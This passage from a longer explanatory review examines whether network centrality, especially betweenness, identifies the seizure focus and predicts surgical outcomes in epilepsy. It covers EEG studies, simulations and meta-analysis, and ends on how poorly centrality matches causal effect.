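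Most of the studies also used short stretches of data around seizures. Geier estimated about 2,100 links in a network of 66 contacts from 2.5-second windows of 500 data points each. He tried windows up to eight times as long on a sample of the data and saw no qualitative difference, so noise from short windows probably doesn't explain his results. But a few minutes around a seizure can't show whether a ranking is typical of the patient, which is why Geier and colleagues also used days-long recordings.

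Electrode placement is harder to correct for. Doctors put electrodes where they expect to find the focus, and contacts on one electrode may be only millimetres apart. Nearby contacts often record overlapping activity, so a region can gain many strong links just because it has many contacts. This would make the focus and the area around it look more central than the rest of the brain even if the tissue there were healthy.

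There is also some evidence that connectivity really does decrease with distance from the focus. *Spatial and spectral structure of local functional connectivity* (2026) analysed an hour of background recording, well away from any seizure, and found greater high-frequency connectivity close to the seizure onset area and lower connectivity far from it. The unusually strong links near the focus could therefore be part of the disease. To distinguish this from an effect of electrode placement, researchers need to compare the focus with healthy tissue of the same kind under similar sampling.

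Hays and colleagues found that the mesial temporal region had strong, dense internal connections whether or not it was epileptogenic. A study without their comparison groups could easily have mistaken this ordinary anatomy for a sign of epilepsy. The strength of the region's links with healthy tissue outside it distinguished the cases where it was the sole source of seizures.

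## Does the most central brain region stay the same over time?

No, the most central site keeps changing in recordings that last for days, partly from minute to minute and partly with the time of day. Betweenness fluctuates far more than strength. The overall pattern of strength is steadier, and summaries of it from different hours predict surgical outcomes about equally well.

### From a recording to a sequence of graphs

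Researchers follow a ranking over time by cutting a long recording into short windows and building a separate graph for each. Geier and colleagues did this in 2013 with about 41 hours of intracranial EEG from one patient, recorded on 60 channels, each sampled 200 times a second. They cut the recording into about 7,200 windows of 4,096 samples, or 20.48 seconds, each.

A longer time window gives a better estimate of each link, but the brain is more likely to change state partway through. In his thesis, Geier treats brain activity as roughly steady over a few tens of seconds.

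Within each window, the team used the Hilbert transform, a standard method, to find the phase of every signal at every moment. The phase is how far a signal is through its current cycle. They then calculated the mean phase coherence, *R*, for each pair of sites. Each window has 1,770 links, one for each pair of the 60 sites.

If all the values of *R* rose together, many centrality scores would change even though no site had changed its position relative to the others. To avoid this, the team replaced each value with its rank:

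$$w_{jk} = \frac{2\,r_{jk}}{N(N-1)}$$

Here *N* is the number of sites, and $r_{jk}$ is the rank of the pair *j* and *k* when all pairs are sorted from weakest to strongest. The weakest link always has weight 1/1,770 and the strongest has weight 1. Only the order of the links can change between windows.

Because of this step, at least half of all pairs add nothing to any node's betweenness. A link's length is the inverse of its weight, so no link is shorter than 1, and a detour through a third site is always longer than 2. A direct link in the stronger half of the ranking has a length of 2 or less, so no detour is shorter. The scores therefore depend entirely on the routes between the more weakly linked pairs.

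Finally, the team computed strength, closeness and betweenness for every node in every window. Each node therefore has three series of about 7,200 scores, and the nodes can be ranked within each window.

### One patient over 41 hours

All three measures fluctuated widely, on both short and long timescales. Neither the focus nor its immediate surroundings consistently ranked highest on any measure. Over the whole recording, the most central sites were far from the focus and differed between measures. Strength and closeness followed similar courses, but betweenness did not. The patient had three seizures during the recording, and no measure changed clearly before them.

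This patient became seizure-free after surgery on the left temporal lobe, so removing tissue can evidently stop seizures even when the focus hasn't consistently ranked high on any of these measures.

One patient can't show what is typical, and Geier and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They could not say whether their results differed from those of earlier studies, such as Wilke and colleagues', because of the patients or the methods. Their shared reference may also have favoured remote sites, because it came from two contacts outside the focal region.

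The 2013 review *Evolving networks in the human epileptic brain* also describes large long-term fluctuations in node centrality and suggests they might reflect daily rhythms.

### Daily rhythms

Geier and Lehnertz followed this up in 17 patients and published the results in the journal *Chaos* in 2017. According to AIP Publishing's *New Analysis of Brain Network Activity Offers Unique Insight Into Epileptic Seizures* (2017), the importance of individual nodes fluctuated over periods from tens of seconds to days. Geier told the publisher that brain regions "take turns in importance". The researchers attributed these fluctuations largely to patients' normal daily rhythms and only minimally to the disease.

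In his thesis, Geier measured each node's variability as the standard deviation of its score over time, divided by its mean. The median was about 10% for strength and 200% for betweenness, where some nodes exceeded 1,000%. Betweenness can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation twice the mean implies that a node scores close to zero most of the time and occasionally peaks. A node could easily rank first in one window and near the bottom soon afterwards. Nodes in the focus varied about as much as nodes elsewhere.

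The largest slow fluctuations repeated roughly every 24, 12 or 8 hours. Geier lists daily routines, mental activity and doses of epilepsy medication as possible causes.

A ranking can also follow a daily rhythm in people without epilepsy. Bröhl, von Wrede and Lehnertz (2023), in *Impact of biological rhythms on the importance hierarchy of constituents*, recorded scalp EEG from eight people for four to eight days. Three of the eight had no disorder of the central nervous system. Every node's centrality had a 24-hour component, though its size varied. The top-ranked sites also shifted between day and night, between the parietal region and the area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. (The paper's results and discussion give opposite accounts of which area ranks higher by day.)

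Bröhl and colleagues also found that the node with the highest average importance was not always the one that ranked first most often, so "the most central region over the whole recording" can refer to either. For example, a node that always comes second can have the highest average without ever ranking first.

Accounts of the 17 patients differ on which region was most often the most central. Rings, von Wrede and Lehnertz (2019), in *Precursors of seizures due to specific spatial-temporal modifications*, summarise the *Chaos* paper as finding that the seizure onset zone ranked first most of the time by strength, but that remote regions ranked first most of the time by betweenness. In Geier's thesis, the onset zone ranked first for the longest time in the median patient by both measures, but the differences between regions were not statistically significant.

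The method of scoring a region may explain the discrepancy. Geier again used each region's upper quartile, and notes that when he used the highest-scoring contact instead, the results closely followed the number of contacts in each region. Patients also varied greatly, with each region ranking first for most of the recording in at least one patient and rarely or never in another.

The identity of the most central region did not help predict seizures either. Geier compared the four hours before seizures with seizure-free periods and found no significant difference on average. Some individual seizures followed a significant change, but such changes were just as common before randomly chosen times. Shorter pre-seizure periods, down to 30 minutes, gave similar results.

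### Changes in the hours before a seizure

A node's centrality could still change before a seizure without the node ever ranking first. Rings and colleagues looked for such changes in more than 3,200 hours of recordings from 38 patients, covering 97 seizures. They compared each node's centrality in the four hours before seizures with its centrality in seizure-free periods. They called a node predictive if the two distributions differed significantly, and if the difference was larger than with any of 19 sets of made-up seizure times.

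The made-up times help rule out daily rhythms as an explanation, which matters because seizures can follow rhythms too. *Functional brain networks of patients with epilepsy exhibit pronounced multiscale periodicities* links cycles in these networks to seizure onset. Suppose all of a patient's seizures come in the morning, and a node's centrality also peaks every morning. The node will seem to predict seizures even if it is unrelated to them. Made-up seizures with the same spacing but at another hour fall on a different part of the cycle, and if they produce an equally large difference, as they can, the node fails the test.

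Using strength, Rings and colleagues found 210 predictive nodes, about 10% of the total. None were in the seizure onset zone, and they were not hubs either. Their median relative rank was 0.57 before seizures and 0.56 between seizures, on a scale where 0.5 is the middle.

The links between predictive nodes often changed before seizures too. These links strengthened by about 20%, but the nodes' total strength rose by only about 3%, so their other links must have weakened. The nodes' betweenness rose by about 50%. Rings and colleagues conclude that shortest paths shift before a seizure, turning these nodes into bottlenecks.

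Betweenness fluctuates a great deal, so its 50% rise was probably no larger, relative to ordinary fluctuations, than the 3% rise in strength. If these nodes varied as much as those of Geier's 17 patients, the rise in betweenness would be about a quarter of a standard deviation and the rise in strength about a third.

Some of the predictive nodes may also be false positives. A node unrelated to seizures has a one in 20 chance of showing a bigger difference for the real seizure times than for any of the 19 made-up sets. The 210 nodes are about twice as many as chance alone would produce. But betweenness identified only 126 nodes, or about 6% of the total, which is barely above the 5% expected by chance. The requirement for a significant difference should remove some false positives, but the evidence that betweenness identifies particular nodes before seizures is still weak.

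The location of the most central node before seizures is even less informative, because picking a contact at random would give a similar result. The node was in a remote region about two-thirds of the time, in the onset zone almost a third of the time, and in the neighbourhood less than 10% of the time. Those regions had about 71%, 23% and 6% of the contacts, respectively.

Chance is a less plausible explanation for the absence of predictive nodes in the onset zone, since an even spread would put about 48 of the 210 there. However, Rings and colleagues considered only regions with more predictive nodes than expected by chance, so they may have excluded a few scattered nodes.

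In *Reconfiguration of human evolving large-scale epileptic brain networks prior to seizures*, Fruengel, Bröhl and colleagues (2020) analysed largely the same recordings with four centrality measures and did find predictive nodes in the onset zone. Among the 23 patients who had any predictive nodes, 227 of 1,316 nodes (17%) were predictive on at least one measure. The share across all 38 patients is lower. Testing each node on four measures also gave it four chances to count as predictive by luck.

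| Measure | Predictive nodes | Predictive on this measure only |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | 110 | 13 |
| Closeness | 117 | 19 |
| Eigenvector | 66 | 37 |
| Betweenness | 72 | 47 |

About half of the 227 nodes were predictive on only one measure. The largest group predictive on more than one measure was the 71 nodes that were predictive on strength and closeness but not on the other two. Only four were predictive on just strength and eigenvector centrality, which is surprising because those two measures ranked nodes almost identically in Geier's seizure recordings.

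The choice of weights may explain this. Fruengel and colleagues used the raw values of *R* rather than their ranks. If every link strengthens by 10%, every node's strength and closeness also rise by 10%. Betweenness doesn't change, because every path shortens by the same proportion. Eigenvector centrality, as usually scaled, doesn't change either.

Fruengel and colleagues found that links across the network strengthened on average before seizures. The average rank of predictive nodes was again near the middle and did not change significantly. Many of the 71 nodes may therefore have changed simply because the whole network became more synchronised.

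### Why a summary can be steadier than its parts

In *Interictal intracranial electroencephalography for predicting surgical success*, Wang, Sinha and colleagues (2020) found much more stability in surgical patients. They analysed an hour of recording from each of 55 patients, taken at least two hours from any seizure. They correlated the signals in 2-second windows, averaged the results into one network per patient and calculated each node's strength. They then compared the contacts in tissue that surgeons later removed with those in spared tissue.

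Their summary score considers every possible pair of one removed and one spared contact. Ignoring ties, it is

$$D_{RS} = \frac{\text{number of pairs in which the spared contact has the greater strength}}{\text{number of removed contacts} \times \text{number of spared contacts}}$$

A score of 0 means every removed contact had greater strength than every spared one, 1 means the reverse, and 0.5 means there was no overall difference.

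This score distinguished patients who became seizure-free from those who did not, with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.7. Given one patient of each kind, it would rank them correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It worked only after the team corrected for correlated signals between nearby contacts. In the 27 patients who had at least 20 removed and 20 spared contacts, the AUC was 0.91.

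The choice of time segment made little difference. The team repeated the analysis on two more hours from nearly all the patients, each at least four hours away from the other segments, and accuracy was similar. Even 10-second segments typically did not perform significantly worse than the full hour, although their results varied more. Node strengths from different hours had an average correlation of 0.946.

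These results are compatible with the large fluctuations seen in Bonn. Wang and colleagues measured strength, which varied far less than betweenness in Geier's patients, and they averaged 1,800 windows to get each one-hour network. Most changes in rank also don't affect their score.

Suppose surgeons remove 20 contacts and spare 20. The removed contacts rank in the top 20 in every window, but their order changes at random. Each ranks first only 5% of the time, so there is no lasting "most central site". The score is still 0 in every window, because every removed contact outranks every spared one. If the contacts in 20th and 21st place swap, only one of the 400 pairs of removed and spared contacts changes order, and the score moves by 0.0025.

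Because any order within the removed group gives the same result, the score can't identify a single target for surgery. Wang and colleagues also warn against treating their findings as direct evidence that the networks are stable.

Averaging over time also makes a summary steadier, but it works best when the samples are spread out. Averaging over an hour removes much of the minute-to-minute noise, but not a 24-hour rhythm. *Temporal stability of intracranial electroencephalographic abnormality maps for localizing epileptogenic tissue* (Wang, Schroeder and colleagues, 2023) tested this in more than 4,800 hours of recordings from 39 patients. The researchers scored how abnormal the signal power was in each brain region, not how central the region was, then compared removed and spared regions in the same way as before.

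Five 30-second segments from random times predicted the outcome of surgery better than one did, but adding consecutive segments barely helped. In 28 of the 39 patients, the score was on the same side of 0.5 in at least 80% of windows. The median score over the whole recording had an AUC of 0.69, and accuracy was similar whether or not the data came from within an hour of a seizure. So this different kind of measure also fluctuated from window to window, but its median was still useful.

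### Predicting a seizure and causing one

The Bonn studies only observed the patients, so they can't show whether altering a predictive node would make seizures more or less likely.

A third factor may have caused both the network changes and the seizures. Fruengel and colleagues note that doctors had reduced the patients' epilepsy medication for the presurgical assessment, and that many patients were short of sleep. Either could make seizures more likely and alter the network. A node's centrality could then change before a seizure without helping to cause it.

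Betweenness is particularly hard to interpret causally because a node's score can change when nothing has happened at the node, as D's did in the seven-node graph. Fruengel and colleagues accept that the bottlenecks could be a by-product of changes elsewhere, but also suggest that these nodes might form a backbone of the network.

Rings and colleagues make the stronger claim that their findings indicate the seizure onset zone does not generate seizures. They propose that input from remote regions allows or pushes the zone to seize. They suggest that later changes near the zone are only delayed by-products of this process, but acknowledge that confirming this requires identifying causal relationships.

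Fruengel and colleagues point out that the onset zone might recruit remote regions before a seizure, or remote regions might recruit the onset zone. Their networks can't show which happens because they are based on phase coherence, which has no direction. The researchers also found no significant correlation between whether a patient had predictive nodes and how well surgery worked.

The London studies are closer to a causal test because they predict the result of an actual intervention. Wang and colleagues suggest using the method to compare possible operations by computer before surgery. But each patient had only the operation that clinicians chose, so the data can't show what would have happened if surgeons had removed different tissue.

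## Does removing a central brain region stop seizures?

Seizures sometimes stop after surgeons remove a hub, but patients have also become seizure-free when surgery left their hubs in place. One study found worse outcomes when surgeons removed sites with high betweenness. In simulations, the effect of removing a region depends heavily on how the rest of the network is connected, which may explain the mixed results.

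### Surgery as an experiment

Surgery is the closest this field has to an ablation experiment, and it tests cause and effect in a way that recordings alone can't. Surgeons remove tissue, and doctors then track the patient's seizures, usually for at least a year.

Surgery is still a crude experiment. A researcher can remove one unit from an artificial network, put it back and try another, but a patient usually has one operation, and surgeons can't put the tissue back. Surgeons also remove many sites together, so a successful operation doesn't show which site mattered. In *Virtual resection predicts surgical outcome for drug-resistant epilepsy*, Kini, Bernabei and colleagues (2019) studied 28 patients whose operations removed about a fifth of the recorded sites on average.

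There is no untreated comparison group either, so researchers compare patients who became seizure-free with patients who did not. These groups can differ in other ways, because surgeons choose what to remove for clinical reasons. For example, in a group of 91 patients from Amsterdam, 77% of those who had temporal lobe surgery became seizure-free, compared with 50% of those who had surgery elsewhere. Where surgeons operate also affects how central the removed tissue is likely to be. A link between hub removal and seizure freedom could arise just because some lobes are easier to treat.

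When an operation fails, past records can't show whether a different target would have worked (Sinha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Intracranial electroencephalographic connectivity analysis to localize epileptogenic networks*).

### Outcomes after removing hubs

The most direct evidence on betweenness goes against removing hubs. Grobelny, London and colleagues (2018), in *Betweenness centrality of intracranial electroencephalography networks and surgical epilepsy outcome*, built networks from recordings of 123 seizures in 36 patients, 22 of whom became seizure-free after surgery. Removing nodes that had high betweenness in the middle of a seizure was associated with worse outcomes (p < 0.001) in three successive frequency groups. The researchers suggest that these hubs may be protective, as part of a network that inhibits seizures or helps end them.

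This result has other possible explanations. The team also found that patients with more high-betweenness nodes between and after seizures were less likely to become seizure-free, regardless of what surgeons removed. If those patients also have more such nodes during seizures, surgeons will tend to remove more of them, and removal will look harmful even if it has no effect. The hubs may instead have been relays next to the focus, as in many of Geier's recordings, and surgeons who removed them may have missed the focus itself. The sample is also smaller than the number of seizures suggests, because each patient has only one surgical outcome.

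Stam (2024), in *Hub overload and failure as a final common pathway*, calls the study "somewhat atypical". But the stimulation experiments by van Blooijs and colleagues had a similar result. In patients who became seizure-free, the removed tissue tended to have lower betweenness than the spared tissue, although the difference was not quite significant (p = .06). The removed tissue also had higher out-degree, so whether these successful operations removed hubs depends on the measure used.

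Studies using other centrality measures give more support for removing hubs. In *Quantifying hubness to predict surgical outcomes in epilepsy*, Gong, Roth and colleagues (2024) analysed recordings made between seizures in 69 patients, 45 of whom were seizure-free a year after surgery. They estimated links using imaginary coherence, which, like the phase lag index, ignores activity that reaches two sites at the same moment. They then measured how much the removed tissue overlapped with the network's hubs.

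The overlap differed between the two groups in the fast gamma band, 80–200 Hz (p = .025). The result was similar when the team ranked nodes by eigenvector centrality, closeness or PageRank, which is related to eigenvector centrality. The overlap alone had an AUC of 0.66. Adding the type of surgery (cutting the tissue out or destroying it in place) raised the AUC to 0.71.

This is modest evidence. The team examined several frequency bands, and unless the p-value already accounts for that, the result would not remain significant after a strict correction for three or more. But a hub measure could still add information, because overlap with the seizure onset zone did not distinguish the groups at all. Surgeons usually aim to remove that zone, so the overlap may vary too little between patients to be informative.

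Stam also describes a study of 198 seizures in 27 patients that used transfer entropy to estimate links. Good outcomes were more common when surgeons removed a higher percentage of the hubs. *Functional connectivity discriminates epileptogenic states and predicts surgical outcome* reports that removing high-strength nodes was associated with good outcomes in children, in some frequency bands of recordings made before, after and between seizures. However, the researchers chose the cut-offs that best separated good from poor outcomes in the same patients, which makes a significant result easier to find.

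### Hubs across the whole brain

Electrodes inside the skull cover only part of the brain and cluster around the suspected focus. This uneven coverage can inflate the measured connectivity there, as *Addressing spatial bias in intracranial EEG functional connectivity analyses* also warns. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) avoids this problem by recording the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Researchers can use these recordings to estimate activity in every region, though less precisely than with electrodes in the tissue.

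An early MEG study by Nissen and colleagues looked very promising. They reduced each patient's network to a minimum spanning tree, which keeps just enough strong links to connect all the regions without any loops, and ranked the regions by betweenness. The hubs lay inside the removed area in 8 of 14 seizure-free patients and in none of the 8 other patients. (Stam gives the first figure as 9, but 8 matches the reported accuracy of 73%.)

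Nissen and colleagues failed to replicate their finding in a larger group of 94 patients, 64 of them seizure-free. Their algorithm predicted outcomes with 49% accuracy.

Di Gaetano, Santos and colleagues (2025) reanalysed data from 91 of these patients, 62 of whom became seizure-free, in *Neighbourhood topology unveils pathological hubs in the brain networks of epilepsy-surgery patients*. They divided each brain into 90 regions, estimated the links between regions with the phase lag index and kept about 5% of them. They then used betweenness and seven other measures to compare the removed regions with their direct neighbours in the network and with all the remaining regions. Several of these measures describe the network around a region rather than the region itself.

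The removed regions and their neighbours tended to be more central than the rest of the brain. Across the group, the neighbours were slightly more central than the removed regions. But individual patients varied a great deal, and the removed regions had significantly higher betweenness than the spared ones in only 6 of the 91 patients.

Whether the removed regions or their neighbours were more central did not predict the outcome (AUC 0.46, slightly worse than guessing). Comparing either set with the rest of the brain predicted it slightly better, with AUCs of 0.62 and 0.64, and a combined score reached 0.68. However, no difference between the outcome groups was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

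Another positive MEG result was weaker when the same team tried to repeat it. Ramaraju, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Removal of Interictal MEG-Derived Network Hubs Is Associated With Postoperative Seizure Freedom*, studied 31 patients, 12 of whom became seizure-free, and separated the outcome groups with an AUC of 0.76. They ranked regions by strength, not betweenness. Di Gaetano and colleagues applied the method to their 91 patients and got an AUC of at most 0.65. The replication was inexact because they estimated the links differently, but the original study's smaller sample may also have produced an unusually good result. *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy* (2026) still cites the original finding to support the idea that disrupting hubs helps control seizures.

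Surgery seems able to stop seizures without removing a hub, which also fits Geier and colleagues' seizure-free patient, whose focus did not consistently rank high. Di Gaetano and colleagues suggest that seizures may start in one place and spread through a nearby pathological hub. If so, removing the starting point, the hub or the connection between them could be enough. This explanation is plausible, but surgical outcomes alone can hardly refute it, because it allows for success whether or not surgeons remove the hub.

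### Simulated surgery

A simulation lets researchers test the removal of different regions from the same network. They start with a network, either estimated from a patient's data or invented, and give every node equations that let it switch between normal and seizure-like activity. They run the model, delete a node, run it again and compare the amount of seizure activity.

Goodfellow, Rummel and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of brain network ictogenicity predicts outcome from epilepsy surgery*, did this for 16 patients. They built each network from the first half of a recorded seizure. Every node contained a model of interacting populations of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, with random noise that could push it into abnormal discharges. The researchers adjusted the overall strength of the links until the network spent half its time discharging. Then they cut all the links to and from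 one node and repeated the run with the same noise. The node's score is

$$NI_i = \frac{B_{\text{before}} - B_{\text{after}}^{(i)}}{B_{\text{before}}}$$

where *B* is the share of time the network spends discharging and *NI* stands for node ictogenicity, the node's contribution to generating seizures. A node scores 1 if removing it stops all discharges and 0 if removing it makes no difference. Replacing the single node with all the sites that surgeons removed gives a score for the actual operation.

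Of the 16 patients, 11 had few or no disabling seizures after surgery, and 5 had no worthwhile improvement. The simulated benefit of surgery separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.87, and the team's cut-off classified 14 of the 16 patients correctly. For three of the five patients with poor outcomes, removing the same number of random nodes in the model worked better than simulating their actual surgery. These results are encouraging, but with only five poor outcomes, classifying one of those patients differently would change the specificity by 20 percentage points.

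The simulations also show why recordings can mislead surgeons. In one six-node network, discharges appeared in only three nodes, but the three quiet nodes also contributed substantially to generating them. A surgeon who removed only the visibly active tissue would miss quiet regions like these.

Hebbink, Meijer and colleagues (2017), in *Phenomenological network models*, tested all 218 ways to connect four nodes with directed edges, counting arrangements that differ only in their labels as one. For each arrangement, they simulated one version with four normal nodes and four versions in which a different node was hyperexcitable, meaning that it switched into seizure activity more readily, for a total of 1,090 networks. They counted a seizure when at least three nodes were in seizure activity at the same time.

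Of these networks, 387 had more than one seizure an hour, including 72 with no hyperexcitable node at all. The researchers then removed each node in turn and simulated another five hours. Removing a "driver", a node that sends input to others but receives none, was typically more effective than removing the hyperexcitable node, even if the driver was normal. Removing the hyperexcitable node could even increase seizures if it was part of a loop and its removal turned another node into a driver. The main exception was a network without loops in which the hyperexcitable node was itself a driver. Removing or isolating that node reduced seizures drastically.

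A driver has no incoming edges, so no path between two other nodes can pass through it, and its directed betweenness is always 0. In these small networks, the best node to remove was therefore often one with the lowest possible betweenness.

Larger simulations also separate the place where seizures appear from the best place to operate. Lopes, Goodfellow and Terry (2019), in *A Model-Based Assessment of the Seizure Onset Zone Predictive Power*, created 1,010 artificial networks of 64 nodes. Each node followed a simple equation:

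$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = (1-\cos\theta_i) + (1+\cos\theta_i)\,I_i(t)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the node's phase, and $I_i$ is the sum of the node's excitability, random noise and input from its neighbours. The phase settles at a fixed value when $I_i$ is negative, which represents normal activity, and keeps cycling when $I_i$ is positive, which represents a seizure.

The researchers compared how much time each node spent in seizures with how much removing that node reduced them. The two measures agreed when a few hyperexcitable nodes sat in an otherwise uniform network. They disagreed in networks where a few nodes had far more links than the rest. Many nodes in these networks spent a lot of time in seizures, but removing any one of them usually helped little. The effect of a removal depended largely on the network's structure, even though excitability largely determined where seizures appeared.

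Lopes and colleagues also note that the effect of removing a node correlates strongly with its degree. This supports targeting hubs, but hubs defined by degree rather than betweenness. The correlation is also partly built into the model, because seizures spread through links and removing a high-degree node deletes the most links.

Kini and colleagues took a simpler approach that involves no simulated seizures. For each second of recording, they calculated the network's synchronizability, a measure of how easily activity could spread through it. They took the Laplacian, a matrix built from the network's links, and divided its second-smallest eigenvalue by its largest:

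$$s = \frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

Then they deleted nodes and calculated *s* again. The deleted nodes are "synchronizing" if *s* falls and "desynchronizing" if it rises. In the seven-node graph, deleting D splits the network in two and *s* falls from 0.061 to 0, so D is synchronizing. Deleting A raises *s* to 0.077, so A is desynchronizing. These labels depend only on the change in *s*, not on what either node does in a seizure.

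In the 28 patients, 17 of whom had good outcomes, removing synchronizing regions was associated with better results. The researchers suggest that sparing desynchronizing regions might also help, which is similar to the idea of protective hubs. They also predicted outcomes with an AUC of 0.89, using the change in synchronizability from before a seizure to during it. That change is measured across the whole recorded network, so it may identify patients who are likely to do well without showing which tissue surgeons should remove.

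### What the simulations assume

In the models that simulate seizures, any node can produce seizure activity. Hebbink and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check this assumption in a living brain, because other regions always influence the one being measured. Goodfellow and colleagues also gave every node in the patient networks the same excitability. They set the networks to discharge half the time so that changes would be easier to detect, although most patients spend far less time in seizures.

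Goodfellow and colleagues set a node's score to 0 whenever removing that node alone increased discharges. This makes sense in a search for surgical targets, but it means a protective hub, the kind of node Grobelny and colleagues think they found, gets the same score as a node whose removal has no effect.

A further problem is that simulations using functional networks can underestimate the effect of removing a node. In the three-node chain from earlier, C influences E only through D, but the functional network also has a direct link from C to E. Deleting D from that network leaves this link in place, so the simulated seizure can still travel from C to E, although removing D from the real system would disconnect them.

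Brains also change after surgery in ways that deleting a node does not capture. *Network reorganisation following anterior temporal lobe resection* compared changes in patients' networks with the predictions of a null model. Removing a region forces some shortest paths to take other routes, so the betweenness of the remaining regions can rise or fall. Some regions changed as predicted, but in one region betweenness fell when the model predicted a rise. The researchers suggest that some of that region's connections had degenerated after surgery.

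### Hubs that the healthy brain needs

A region may have high betweenness because the brain needs it for ordinary tasks. Stam writes that healthy hubs carry a disproportionate share of the brain's information flow, and that damage to hubs after a stroke is associated with poorer cognitive recovery. *Ictal-onset localization through effective connectivity analysis based on RNN-GC* (Wang, Liu and Yang, 2024) analyses three seizures from one patient and warns that removing a high-betweenness region may cause the patient to lose a normal function.

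Damage from removing a hub therefore doesn't show that the hub causes seizures. If speech and the spread of seizures both depend on signals that pass through D in the seven-node graph, removing D disrupts both, just as it stopped the twitch and the blink. The loss of speech shows only that D was needed for speech, and the disruption of seizures doesn't show that they began at D.

A region with a normal function can still be a surgical target. Hebbink and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus may be a normal driver in some patients, which could explain why removing it helps even when seizures arise in the neocortex. Di Gaetano and colleagues raise the possibility that the hubs they found near the removed tissue were normal. If so, operations that target such hubs might control seizures best but also have serious side effects.

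The outcome studies can't distinguish these cases because they grade surgery on the Engel scale or a similar one from the International League Against Epilepsy (ILAE), and both measure seizures. A patient who stops having seizures but loses some memory still counts as a success. Researchers would also need to test memory, language and other functions before calling a region a causal locus of seizures.

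### Does network analysis improve on standard evaluation?

In March 2026, Sinha and colleagues reviewed studies of connectivity in intracranial EEG for an ILAE task force. They screened 2,881 studies and pooled 25, covering 909 adults who had surgery and at least a year of follow-up. The review includes many methods of analysing connectivity, among them those of Grobelny, Gong and Kini and their colleagues, so it doesn't test betweenness in particular.

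For each patient, the team asked whether the network method agreed with the surgeons about where to operate:

| | Good outcome | Poor outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Method agreed with surgeons | Counts for the method | Counts against it |
| Method disagreed | Counts against it | Left out |

They left out the last group because nobody had tested the method's alternative target. The method's success rate is the number of patients in the top-left cell divided by the total in the three remaining cells. They compared this rate with the share of all patients who had a good outcome after standard evaluation.

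The pooled odds ratio was 1.36 in favour of network analysis (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.69). If standard evaluation succeeded in 60% of patients, this would correspond to 67% for the network method. The method did not choose the operations, and the two percentages have different denominators, so the difference doesn't mean that another 7% of patients would become seizure-free. The odds ratio is also probably somewhat too high, because the reviewers used the cut-off in each study that best separated good outcomes from poor ones.

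No single study showed a significant benefit. There were also signs that small studies with null results had gone unpublished. When the team used a standard correction that added seven hypothetical missing studies, the odds ratio fell to 1.18 (interval 0.97 to 1.44), which is no longer statistically distinguishable from no benefit.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that connectivity analysis offers "modest but consistent" added value as a complement to standard evaluation. "Consistent" seems too strong given the corrected result, although the estimate still suggests a small benefit. They found no significant difference between directed and undirected networks, or between recordings made around seizures and those made between seizures. They calculate that reliably detecting an odds ratio of 1.5 would take about 1,300 patients, more than all 25 studies had together.

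Because adding more patients would not solve the problem of the untested targets, the team calls for prospective studies, in which researchers use connectivity to define the surgical target in advance and then follow the outcome. The EPINOV trial in France is a step in this direction. It combines connectivity maps from intracranial EEG with computer models to guide surgical decisions.

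## When does a node's position predict its causal effect?

A node's position predicts its causal effect when the edges represent causal influence and the centrality measure matches the way that influence spreads. Otherwise, position is often a weak predictor. The best evidence comes from simulations, where researchers know every cause because they built the system. In one large set of simulations, the most central node was usually no more likely than a randomly chosen node to be the strongest cause.

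### One graph, several causal structures

Suppose three variables, X, Y and Z, form either a chain, in which X causes Y and Y causes Z, or a fork, in which Y causes both X and Z. Researchers often draw an edge between two variables if they remain correlated after accounting for all the others (a partial correlation). In both the chain and the fork, X and Z are unrelated once Y is accounted for, so both give the same undirected graph, X-Y-Z, in which Y has all the betweenness.

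Suppose raising a cause by one unit raises each of its direct effects by one unit. In the chain, raising X by one raises Y and Z by one each, so X has a summed effect of 2.

| Node | Betweenness in both | Summed effect in the chain | Summed effect in the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Y is the strongest cause in the fork, X in the chain from X to Z, and Z in the chain from Z to X, yet all three structures give the same graph. More data may not distinguish them. If the relationships are linear and the noise is Gaussian, all three can produce exactly the same data, given suitable coefficients and amounts of noise.

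Ordinary correlations can mislead in other ways. They hid the relay D in the earlier chain from C to E, and they can also promote a node that causes nothing. If X and Z are independent causes of Y, each correlates with Y but not with the other, so Y again has all the betweenness, even though changing Y affects neither of them. *What Do Centrality Measures Measure in Psychological Networks?* uses a common effect like this to warn that treating the most central symptom might not change any other symptom. (The paper describes a partial correlation network, but there a common effect usually creates an edge between its two causes, so the example fits ordinary correlations better.)

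Y's high betweenness in the chain helps identify where to block a change, because holding Y fixed stops X from affecting Z. X is the better target for starting a change.

### How weak the match is

*Node centrality measures are a poor substitute for causal inference* (Dablander and Hinne, 2019) tested centrality on larger systems, using generated directed graphs without loops, with 10 to 50 nodes and a wide range of densities. Some graphs were random, while others had tight clusters, a few nodes with many links, or links mainly between nearby nodes, as in a brain. Each variable was a weighted sum of its direct causes plus random noise. The weights had a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so about 73% were positive.

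They drew 5,000 observations from each graph and used them to estimate an undirected network of partial correlations, much as a researcher would with real data. Then they ranked the nodes by degree, strength, closeness, betweenness and eigenvector centrality, and compared these rankings with the true causal ranking. They repeated this 500 times for each combination of graph type, size and density.

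Their main causal measure is the amount by which the behaviour of the whole system changes when they cut all the arrows leaving a node:

$$CE_i = KL\left(P \,\|\, P_{\text{cut}(i)}\right)$$

*P* is the original probability distribution over all the variables. In $P_{\text{cut}(i)}$, the nodes that *i* used to influence receive an unrelated signal with the same distribution as *i*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *KL*, measures how far apart the two distributions are. A second measure, also tested, sums a node's average causal effects on the nodes it points to directly.

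Across the graph types, the mean rank correlation between centrality and causal effect was between 0.3 and 0.5. The middle 80% of individual results ranged from −0.1 to 0.7. In graphs with 30 or more nodes, the correlation fell as density increased and eventually became negative. In most configurations, choosing the most central node found the strongest cause no more often than choosing at random.

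The negative correlations arise partly because a partial correlation network links the causes of a shared effect. A node at the end of many causal chains can have many direct causes, and linking these raises their centrality. Nodes at the start have no causes of their own, so their centrality can't rise in this way, although they tend to have the most influence in a dense graph. This problem affected degree and strength most, and betweenness less.

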